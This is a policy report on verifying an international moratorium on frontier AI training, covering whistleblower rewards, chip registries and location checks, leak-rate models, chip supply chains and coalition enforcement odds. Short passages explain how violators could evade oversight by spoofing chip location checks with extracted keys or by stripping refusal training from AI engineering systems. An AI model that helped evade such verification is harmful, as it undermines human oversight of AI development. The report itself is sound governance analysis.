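Published lists of contributors suggest how many people a large AI project involves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who could expose a hidden data centre, such as builders, security guards, suppliers and accountants. But these were some of the most ambitious projects of their time, and a violator who repeated published methods just above a limit of 10^24 FLOP could probably manage with far fewer people.

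Violators who want to fool monitoring equipment may also need experts in hardware security. One researcher interviewed for the paper thought there were only 100 to 200 such experts in the United States, including graduate students. Inspectors could contact most of the leading ones and invite them to report any suspicious offers.

As AI systems take over more engineering work, a violator may need fewer people. According to the paper, some people will probably still have to build and maintain data centres. The paper also suggests requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but whoever removed it would be another potential informant.

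### Rewards and protected conversations

The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and paid out about $600 million in 2023. Rahman proposes similar rewards for reporting unauthorised training. He cites a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward reports of illegal chip exports. He says it has passed the US Senate. Large rewards could encourage false accusations, so enforcers might pay only when they can confirm a report independently.

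Money does little to help people report violations if they cannot safely contact an inspector. A government may watch its AI researchers and tamper with their computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that member states regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the government could not tell who had talked to the inspectors.

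During the visit, employees could compare their employer's declarations with what they know of the work. An employee who knew of no violation might still notice a false declaration. If the government sent impostors or left important people out, other members of the group could report that. The inspectors would agree in advance to ask only a narrow set of questions, to protect commercial and military secrets.

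Inspectors could also interview uncooperative employees and look for contradictions in their answers. Better lie detectors would make these interviews more effective, but the paper advises against developing them because governments could abuse them. It concedes that a small group of loyal, carefully watched employees might all lie successfully.

Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private groups but low against states. One country's programme cannot easily reach people working on another country's secret project. Visits to inspectors would help, but only in states that agree to them.

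### Following payments and chips

Financial investigators can look for organisations that spend more on computers than their declared business requires. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a dispersed run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million. He argues that private companies in market economies could not easily hide purchases of that size. But he estimates that hardware for a run just above 10^24 FLOP would cost under $2 million, an amount many ordinary companies spend on computers. Governments can also pay from secret budgets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods, because violators can forge documents. However, forgery is riskier if accountants can report it.

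A chip registry records who owns each chip, each time it changes hands and when its owner retires it. It is especially useful against dispersed training because violators have to keep more chips off the registry. Inspectors could check it by visiting sites, installing cameras and giving chips identifiers that are hard to copy.

The registry's main weakness is the stock of chips sold before it existed, millions of which have no publicly known owner. Recent training methods can combine chips of different types and ages, so old, unregistered chips would remain useful to a violator for years.

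### Checking where a chip is

A registry shows where a chip should be, and a location check can help establish whether it is there. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t ÷ 2,

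where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two allows for the journey in each direction. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive early. Each additional server gives another circle that must contain the chip, so its possible location is where all the circles overlap.

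MIRI says that this method gives a chip's general location. Rahman says that authorities could use it to track down the sites of a dispersed network. They would also need other evidence, because the method only narrows a chip's location to an area hundreds of kilometres across. Location checks are better suited to showing that a chip has left the country where its owner registered it. It would also be suspicious if many chips stopped replying at once.

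A violator who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in another device and have that device reply from the declared location. MIRI warns that current chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

Chips already sold do not perform these checks. Rahman says nobody can add the feature later unless the chip already has suitable firmware, the basic software that controls it. MIRI thinks engineers could add hardware to some chips to perform the checks, but they would need access to the chips, which the owner of a hidden site will not give them. The gap will therefore last until existing chips wear out or become too slow to matter.

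Chip designers could also make new chips stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their licences. A related proposal would let chips exchange data at high speed only with other chips in an approved group. Rahman says this would block dispersed training, but that seems doubtful if the restriction applied only to fast links, because dispersed training can use slow ones.

### Short-notice inspections and the six layers

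Inspectors can follow up a suspicion by visiting a site before its owner has time to clear it. Rahman cites the precedent of the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. But the two governments suspended the visits in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia later refused to resume them. Rahman gives such inspections a medium rating against both states and private groups. He also advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites of a network at the same time.

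*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, places such measures in a wider system with six layers. The first consists of security features inside AI chips, which could record what the chips do. Two more use outside equipment: devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

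The table combines Rahman's ratings with the place of each measure in this system.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Place in the six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Location checks use features inside chips; ownership checks fit loosely with outside equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | A layer of their own |
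| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | A supplement, when inspectors are looking for hidden sites |

The ratings are Rahman's judgements rather than measurements. His rating for the registry assumes working location checks, so a registry introduced today should be rated lower.

Some of the six layers are closer to ready than others. According to the RAND paper, violators could probably get around the chip features and outside equipment until researchers solve several difficult problems. States could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable these would be. The paper is also about violations that use thousands of chips for several months, so its optimistic conclusion about having six separate safeguards does not extend to the earlier example of a 100-day run on about 120 chips.

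### Estimating the chance of a leak

The physicist David Robert Grimes has tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that scientists could not have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. He assumes that each person has the same small chance p of revealing the secret in a year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. For a constant number of people N, the chance of exposure within t years is

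L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin was known to cure it. The FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence came out six years after one of its scientists began complaining about it. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did.

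This gave a lowest estimate of 4.09 leaks per million people per year, from PRISM, and a highest estimate about 60 times greater, from the FBI. For a project with 5,000 people that lasts two years, the lowest estimate gives

φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^5,000 ≈ 0.0202

L = 1 − e^(−0.0202 × 2) ≈ 4 per cent.

The highest estimate gives 76 per cent. The next table applies both estimates to projects of different sizes.

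| People who know the secret | Chance of a leak in two years, lowest estimate | Chance of a leak in two years, highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 300 | 0.2 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 5,000 | 4 per cent | 76 per cent |

Leaks of this kind would rarely stop a small, fast project. The leak rate would have to be about 500 times Grimes's highest estimate for enforcers to have a 50% chance of hearing from one of 20 people within 100 days.

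### Problems with the model

The original paper contained a mathematical error. When the number of people involved fell over time, its formula could make the total chance of exposure fall too, as though an exposed secret could become hidden again. The journalist Martin Robbins noticed this but thought it made little difference to the conclusions, as he explains in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017). *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the formula for changing numbers and left the formula for a constant number, used above, unchanged.

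That formula has another weakness. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so the predicted chance of exposure within a year cannot exceed 63 per cent, even if a million people know. Replacing φ with p times the number of people removes this limit. For 5,000 people over two years, the predicted chance is still 4 per cent with the lowest estimate of p, but rises from 76 to 91 per cent with the highest.

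The estimates of p are a bigger problem. Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM. Robbins suggests the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the same calculation would make p a hundred times higher. Grimes says he deliberately chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies his lowest estimate of p to claims about the pandemic, but adds no new evidence about how often people leak.

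In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects that all three cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so the estimates of p may be too high. Counting too many people pushes the estimates down, and there is no way to know which error is larger. Hagen adds that the cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their results in medical journals and deceived mainly the patients.

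Organisations can also divide up the work so that few people understand its purpose. An electrician who installs cables in a data centre may not know which model its owner plans to train. But under a moratorium that requires registration, it may be enough for the electrician to report that the building is full of AI chips.

A leak also achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed the FBI's forensic failures, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. Hagen points out that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they achieve their purpose. A covert training run would need to stay secret only until the model was finished.

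### Why the leak rate could be much higher or lower

None of Grimes's three informants stood to receive a reward like those Rahman proposes. Snowden had to leave the United States and faced criminal charges. Money, legal protection and asylum could make people much more willing to come forward. Foreign intelligence agencies also look for unhappy employees and offer to pay them or help them escape. Grimes's model covers only leaks from inside, so anything outsiders discover for themselves adds to the chance of exposure.

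A closed state can reduce leaks by punishing informants and controlling the press. All three of Grimes's cases come from the United States, where informants could go to journalists. His figures are therefore a poor guide to a secret project in an authoritarian country.

### Secret state programmes

The Soviet Union kept a very large biological weapons programme secret for years. In the early 1970s, it created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that developed the weapons. The work continued after a treaty banning them came into force in 1975. Common estimates put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 or more.

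Western governments had reasons to be suspicious. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. The extent of the programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited four sites in 1991, but their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

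Biopreparat had about as many employees as Grimes assumed for PRISM, but it lasted roughly 15 years before a defector exposed it, compared with six years for PRISM. Grimes's method would give Biopreparat a leak rate of about 1.6 per million people per year, lower than any of his own estimates. This is consistent with fear suppressing leaks, though one case cannot prove it.

Iran began secret work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in about 1985. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence agencies had been watching for some time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than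 through its own work.

| Programme | Time before public exposure | People involved | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 3 years | About 125,000 at its peak | The US government announced it after bombing Hiroshima |
| Biopreparat | About 15 years before the defection, 18 before Russia's admission | 30,000 or more | A defector |
| Natanz | About 2 years of construction | No reliable public figure | An exiled opposition group |
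| Fordow | At least 2 years of construction | No reliable public figure | Foreign intelligence agencies |
| PRISM | About 6 years | Up to 30,000 | A contractor |

Enforcing a moratorium depends on when a government willing to act discovers a secret project, which can be long before the public does. Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, and the public found out only when the United States used one. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had already passed details to the Soviet Union.

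These programmes are also a biased sample, because the table leaves out any secret that nobody has exposed. Even so, the two Iranian plants are encouraging for enforcers, since outsiders learned of both before either had started enriching uranium. A hidden site with 100,000 AI chips would also need a lot of construction, so enforcers might be able to find it before training began. A violator who needs only about 120 chips can put them in an existing building, so enforcers might never get that chance.

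## What each state contributes to enforcement

Inspections, chip registers and rewards for informants all need government support, so the odds of catching a violator depend on which states take part. A state's contribution can take four forms: stopping companies from making new chips, having large numbers of existing chips on its territory, letting inspectors into sites there, and passing on what its intelligence agencies and internet companies observe. Taiwan matters mainly for its chip factories and Malaysia for its data centres, while the United States matters in all four ways.

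### Who can stop new chips

Making an advanced AI chip requires producing logic, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory, then packaging the two together. Outside China, very few companies can do any of these three steps.

| Step | Main companies | Home state | Likely effect of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips | ASML | Netherlands | Prevents new factories but leaves existing ones running |
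| Logic and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Stops nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | Removes two of three main suppliers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | United States | Removes the third |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Stops most orders |

Taiwan could stop production fastest. TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company can package them at a comparable scale. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips, because it would be too large and complex.

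South Korea is nearly as important because it supplies memory for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. But South Korea could not cut off the memory supply while Micron kept selling.

Nobody has tried to halt all chip production, so the best evidence of how quickly it could be done comes from export controls. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that stopped chip factories from clearing advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. In *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the newsletter ChinaTalk, which supports the rule, cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung soon began to pause shipments to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Baidu. This suggests that a coalition could stop deliveries within weeks, although closing a whole industry would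 meet far more resistance than turning away a few customers.

A halt would take longer to affect a state that had prepared for it. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built up large stocks of foreign components in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that leftover and smuggled foreign memory will still let it make about 430,000 units of an older chip in 2026.

Delay also makes the later search harder. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculates that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, each month of negotiation adds about 10 per cent to the compute a register must cover.

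### What China can make by itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 per cent for 2026, even assuming that Huawei makes two million chips.

Many of Huawei's chips still depend on foreign parts. Epoch AI's figures suggest that about 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and the other 990,000 will use Chinese memory. The chips with Chinese memory are each about half as fast as an H100, so together they equal roughly 500,000 H100s. Only about 240,000 of them have high-bandwidth memory. The rest have slower memory, which suits one stage of inference.

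Those 240,000 chips have about as much compute as 120,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days on the optimistic assumptions used earlier, or in about 11 months on the more cautious ones. The run might take longer because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. A coalition without China could stop most of the world's new compute, but China could still make enough chips to exceed any of the proposed limits.

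Epoch AI expects Chinese AI chip production to stay far behind Nvidia's. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, its share in 2028 would still be about 11 per cent. But these percentages are low partly because Nvidia is growing fast. If a coalition halted Nvidia's production, Huawei could become the main source of new AI chips.

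The technology research firm Futurum sees a narrower gap. Its *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory only one generation behind, since the Chinese company CXMT is now shipping an equivalent of what SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. However, CXMT makes it only on a small scale, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Small volumes are a serious handicap for a company competing with Nvidia, but much less so for a violator who needs chips for one cluster.

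The Netherlands also has some influence over Chinese production. SMIC, which makes the logic for Huawei's newest chips, cannot buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030. SMIC uses older machines, some of which ASML still sells to China. Heffernan reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, so a Dutch ban on those sales could slow the growth of Chinese factories. China could retaliate. *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*, in the Hindustan Times, notes that China has already restricted supplies of rare earth minerals to the United States.

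### Where the existing chips are

Millions of chips would remain in use even if production stopped completely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. Smuggling makes the split less certain, because customs records may credit a chip to a country it only passed through.

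The American share of new compute is growing. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but its chips were slower on average.

Large clusters have a similar distribution. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the clusters Epoch AI had counted, and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France had very little. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in this kind of data are lower bounds, because they include only verified systems. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

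China's share of compute is small but more than enough for a violation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the compute there. This implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents, more than 15 times the number needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

### Location, ownership and use

A chip's owner and user may both be based outside the state where it is located. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most developers of the most advanced models use chips that other companies own. A single cluster can therefore involve three governments: one that can send inspectors into the building, one that can give orders to the chips' owner, and one that can give orders to the customer.

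Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) found similar mismatches throughout the AI industry. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that hosting a company's headquarters or factory does not by itself give a government control.

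ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent abroad about a fifth of all the compute they use, and a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A study by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the rented compute at about one million out of a total of 4.6 million and predicts that it will grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report on the Russian technology site ServerNews. All such totals are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, reached a total of 2.8 million in two different ways but claimed to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

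By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. Sites in Johor and Batam together added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, nearly six times what a 100-day run to 10^27 FLOP requires. If Malaysia joined a moratorium, inspectors could visit all three Johor sites without China's consent.

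The United States can also influence foreign data centres without entering them. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in November 2026, after American officials expressed concern. The Commerce Department's new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it consistently, and notes that the rule does not yet cover data centres in the United States. The threshold would also be too high for the strictest moratorium, since 760 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

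Other countries are becoming important hosts. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, names India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates alongside Malaysia as countries that had based their AI ambitions on getting more compute. Voronoi (2025), a data visualisation site, ranks the Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, and Saudi Arabia third with over 7 million. These totals evidently include planned data centres, because the Emirates' figure alone exceeds Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million.

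If the plans go ahead, the Gulf states may therefore matter much more in a few years than they do today. Epoch AI thinks a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 Europe will own about 5 per cent of the world's compute, China 15 per cent, and the rest of the world, excluding the United States, 11 per cent.

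### Which methods need whose consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides ten ways of finding violations into three groups. National technical means don't need the suspected state's consent, access-dependent methods require that state to let inspectors in, and hardware-dependent methods require rules about how companies design and make chips. The table adds what would probably happen to each method if the suspected state stayed out of the agreement, and which other states would then matter.

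| Method | Group | If the suspected state stays out | Other states that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | National technical means | Satellites still work | States with good satellites |
| Whistleblowers | National technical means | Harder and more dangerous | States that offer protection |
| Energy monitoring | National technical means | Requires espionage | States with able intelligence agencies |
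| Customs data | National technical means | Only foreign records remain | Exporters and transit states |
| Financial intelligence | National technical means | Only foreign payments remain visible | States where the sellers and banks are |
| Data centre inspections | Access-dependent | Lost | None |
| Chip factory inspections | Access-dependent | Lost in that state | Other chipmaking states |
| AI developer inspections | Access-dependent | Lost in that state | Hosts of the developer's foreign offices |
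| Chip location tracking | Hardware-dependent | Works only on foreign chips with the feature | States that design and make chips |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | Hardware-dependent | Works only on foreign chips with the feature | States that design and make chips |

The remaining methods are better at finding large facilities than at showing what the chips inside are doing. The paper acknowledges that national technical means have trouble with software violations and determined concealment. Inspectors can do better because they can examine the chips and training records.

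Customs data show why transit states matter. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared official figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling, and finding it required figures from both countries. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These were worth only about $13.4 million in total, but C4ADS believes the true volume is much higher.

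Factory inspections would help enforcers estimate how many chips a state can make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors could work out an upper limit from a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines. If China stayed out, other governments would have to estimate its chip-making capacity from satellite images and ASML's sales records, which would not cover machines made in China.

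Hardware rules depend mainly on the United States, because American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia set a partial precedent for such rules when it sold graphics cards with software to detect cryptocurrency mining. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers are increasingly interested in location checks. But American rules cannot put such features into Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China. If that trend continued, a coalition without China could track a smaller share of the chips there each year.

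The effect of losing a state therefore depends on what it has. If the United States stayed out, inspectors could not visit the sites with most of the world's compute. Without Malaysia, they would lose access to Johor and to useful trade records, although Washington could still put pressure on owners and suppliers. If Taiwan stayed out, inspectors could still visit data centres in every member state, but new chips might keep reaching places they could not visit.

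### Why network monitoring depends most on the host state

Network monitoring is not among the ten methods. Koopmanschap and Barten found cyber or signals intelligence in only two of the eight proposals they compared. One reason to give network monitoring a small role is that a foreign government has few ways to do it without the host state's help.

A satellite can photograph a site in any country, and an exporter can record a shipment before it leaves. But traffic between two sites in one country can stay on domestic lines, out of a foreign agency's reach. The local internet companies can see the traffic and know which customer is using each connection, but usually only their own government can force them to reveal that information.

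Enforcers can see more if the network crosses borders. Suppose a violator has n sites that all exchange data directly with one another, and m of them are in states that belong to the moratorium. The share of links with at least one end in a member state is

1 − (n − m)(n − m − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1)).

If one of ten sites is in a member state, enforcers could observe up to 20 per cent of the links between the sites. With three sites in member states, the share rises to 53 per cent, and with five, to 78 per cent. States that carry traffic between other countries could increase these shares. Enforcers would still have to recognise the traffic.

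If all the sites are in one non-member state, the share is zero. A government with two million H100-equivalents on its own territory does not need sites abroad, so other states' monitoring is much more likely to catch a private group with sites in several member countries than a government training at home.

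## How the odds of enforcement change with the coalition

Only a few governments could build a prohibited system on their own territory and resist pressure to stop. The odds of enforcing a moratorium therefore depend mainly on whether those governments join it. Four possible coalitions illustrate this: the United States alone, the United States with its allies, the United States with China, and nearly every state in the world.

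### The United States alone

If the United States alone adopted the moratorium, its inspectors could enter the sites that hold most of the world's AI compute. American law could also forbid the companies that own those sites from training prohibited models in other countries. It would be harder to keep researchers from taking jobs with foreign developers.

China could keep developing AI as before. The earlier estimate of about six months covers only the time a Chinese company would need to close the American lead. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from today's most advanced models to superintelligence, so a Chinese developer could catch up and still be years away from a dangerous system.

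American agencies would have little trouble following China's progress, because China would have made no promise and would have little reason to hide. Washington could withhold chips and threaten sanctions, but allied governments that had not accepted a moratorium themselves might not help impose one on China.

### The United States and its allies

If the coalition included Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, it could halt nearly all production of advanced AI chips outside China. Developers who wanted to leave the United States would also find fewer countries with enough hardware.

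China would still have its own chip industry and many times the chips it would need to reach 10^27 FLOP. A halt in supplies would therefore probably come too late to prevent China's first prohibited run, but it would limit the number of later runs.

Members would have no inspectors in Chinese data centres, but they would hardly need any to notice if China were training openly. Making China stop would be much harder, because sanctions on an economy that large would hurt the members too, and an attack on the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start a catastrophic war.

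### The United States with China

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose starts with these two countries. They would form an Executive Council to set policy, pay for the agreement and approve inspections of suspected violations. It would also appoint a Director-General, for four years at a time, to run the technical body that tracks chips. The Council could act only if both countries agreed, and each country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

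Other states would join without a seat on the Council, at least at first. The Council could invite some of them to its debates, show them sensitive information, and later admit new members. Scher and colleagues want few states to have a veto so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

But the two states most able to build a prohibited system would also control the inspections. Taken literally, the consensus rule would let either state block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still use its satellites and spies, and would probably treat a refusal as a sign of cheating.

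The draft is much tougher on states that stay out. Only members could own or operate AI chips, or the factories that make them, that could be used to develop superintelligence without supervision. Members would promise to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development elsewhere. They would also presume that anyone who broke the compute limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent.

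Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the United States and China. Members could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on states that still refused. If the United States and China stopped but enforced nothing beyond their borders, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The two powers could put heavy pressure on a smaller state, but neither could easily coerce the other. Each one's most credible threat against the other would be to resume training, which would punish the cheater but also end the moratorium. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

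### Near-universal membership

If nearly every state joined, inspectors could visit sites and compare trade records almost everywhere, and private groups would have fewer places to operate. The coalition would still depend on its two strongest members keeping their word.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties, is a sobering precedent. Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea acquired them after signing and then leaving. Better inspections of the treaty's members would not have stopped the three states that never joined.

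A moratorium would also have to meet a higher standard than nuclear nonproliferation. A world with nine nuclear powers has so far avoided nuclear war, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. People who think superintelligence is less dangerous, or much further away, could reasonably accept a few failures.

### What governments can do after they find a violation

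Under the draft agreement, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could take other steps to disrupt the project, though a process for settling disputes is meant to prevent unnecessary disruption. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recommends that governments agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

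The table compares the main options. It is a rough assessment, since nobody has used any of them to enforce a limit on AI training.

| Response | What it could achieve | Why it might fail | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to supply chips and chipmaking equipment | Limits later and larger training runs | The violator can use chips it already has | The violator builds its own chip industry |
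| Economic sanctions | Makes the project costly for a state that depends on trade | Large economies can hold out for years | Retaliation and economic damage to members |
| Sabotage | Delays training without open fighting | The violator can repair the damage or move the weights | Attacks on members' own data centres and power supplies |
| Military force | Destroys a known site | Hidden sites and copies of the model survive | War, possibly nuclear |

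A small state that imports all its chips might give in to the first two options. Neither is likely to stop China or the United States in time, and other governments would be afraid to use the rest. A coalition that finds a violation by a great power may therefore do very little, and the great power knows this beforehand.

### How breakout time limits the response

Sanctions take months to have much effect, and a violator may not need that long. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their plan leaves too many chips in existence. A country that openly abandoned the agreement could start using its monitored chips for prohibited work almost at once. If members instead dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other governments much longer to intervene.

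They prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue using existing AI systems. They are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough to stop rogue states, but this is the least supported part of their case. By the earlier calculation, a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed 10^24 FLOP within nine hours of its government expelling the inspectors, which is too soon for any council to meet, agree and act.

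A developer can exceed the limit without building something dangerous, however. The same site would need about 13 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. A strict limit gives governments more time between the first breach and a dangerous system, provided they treat that breach as an emergency. They could gain more time by capping the number of chips each state may keep, though this would somewhat restrict permitted uses.

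To catch secret violations, Daley wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, so that governments learn of a run before the developer has copied the model.

### An illustration with numbers

Scher and colleagues worry most about countries outside their agreement and secret state projects inside it. They say it is hard to predict how well their measures against either would work. The calculation below is illustrative, and its inputs are guesses.

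Let a be the chance that a state tries to build a prohibited system during some period, d the chance that others detect the attempt in time, and r the chance that their response then stops it. The chance that the state succeeds is

a × (1 − d × r).

Suppose China stays outside the moratorium and trains openly. It is very likely to try (0.9), others are certain to notice (1.0), and they are unlikely to stop it (0.1). Its chance of success is

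0.9 × (1 − 1.0 × 0.1) = 0.81.

Even if every other state obeyed, there would be only a 19 per cent chance that nobody built a prohibited system.

Now suppose that both great powers have joined and that each has inputs of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Five smaller states that could also try have inputs of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. Each great power has an 11.6 per cent chance of success, and each smaller state 3.7 per cent. If their attempts are independent, the chance that none of the seven succeeds is

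(1 − 0.116)² × (1 − 0.037)⁵ ≈ 65 per cent.

The table applies the same method to all four coalitions. Each set of three numbers gives a, d and r in that order. The smaller states are members in the second and fourth rows and outsiders in the other two.

| Coalition | United States | China | Each of five smaller states | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.3, 1.0, 0.3 | 5 per cent |
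| United States and allies | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 14 per cent |
| United States and China | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.3, 1.0, 0.8 | 57 per cent |
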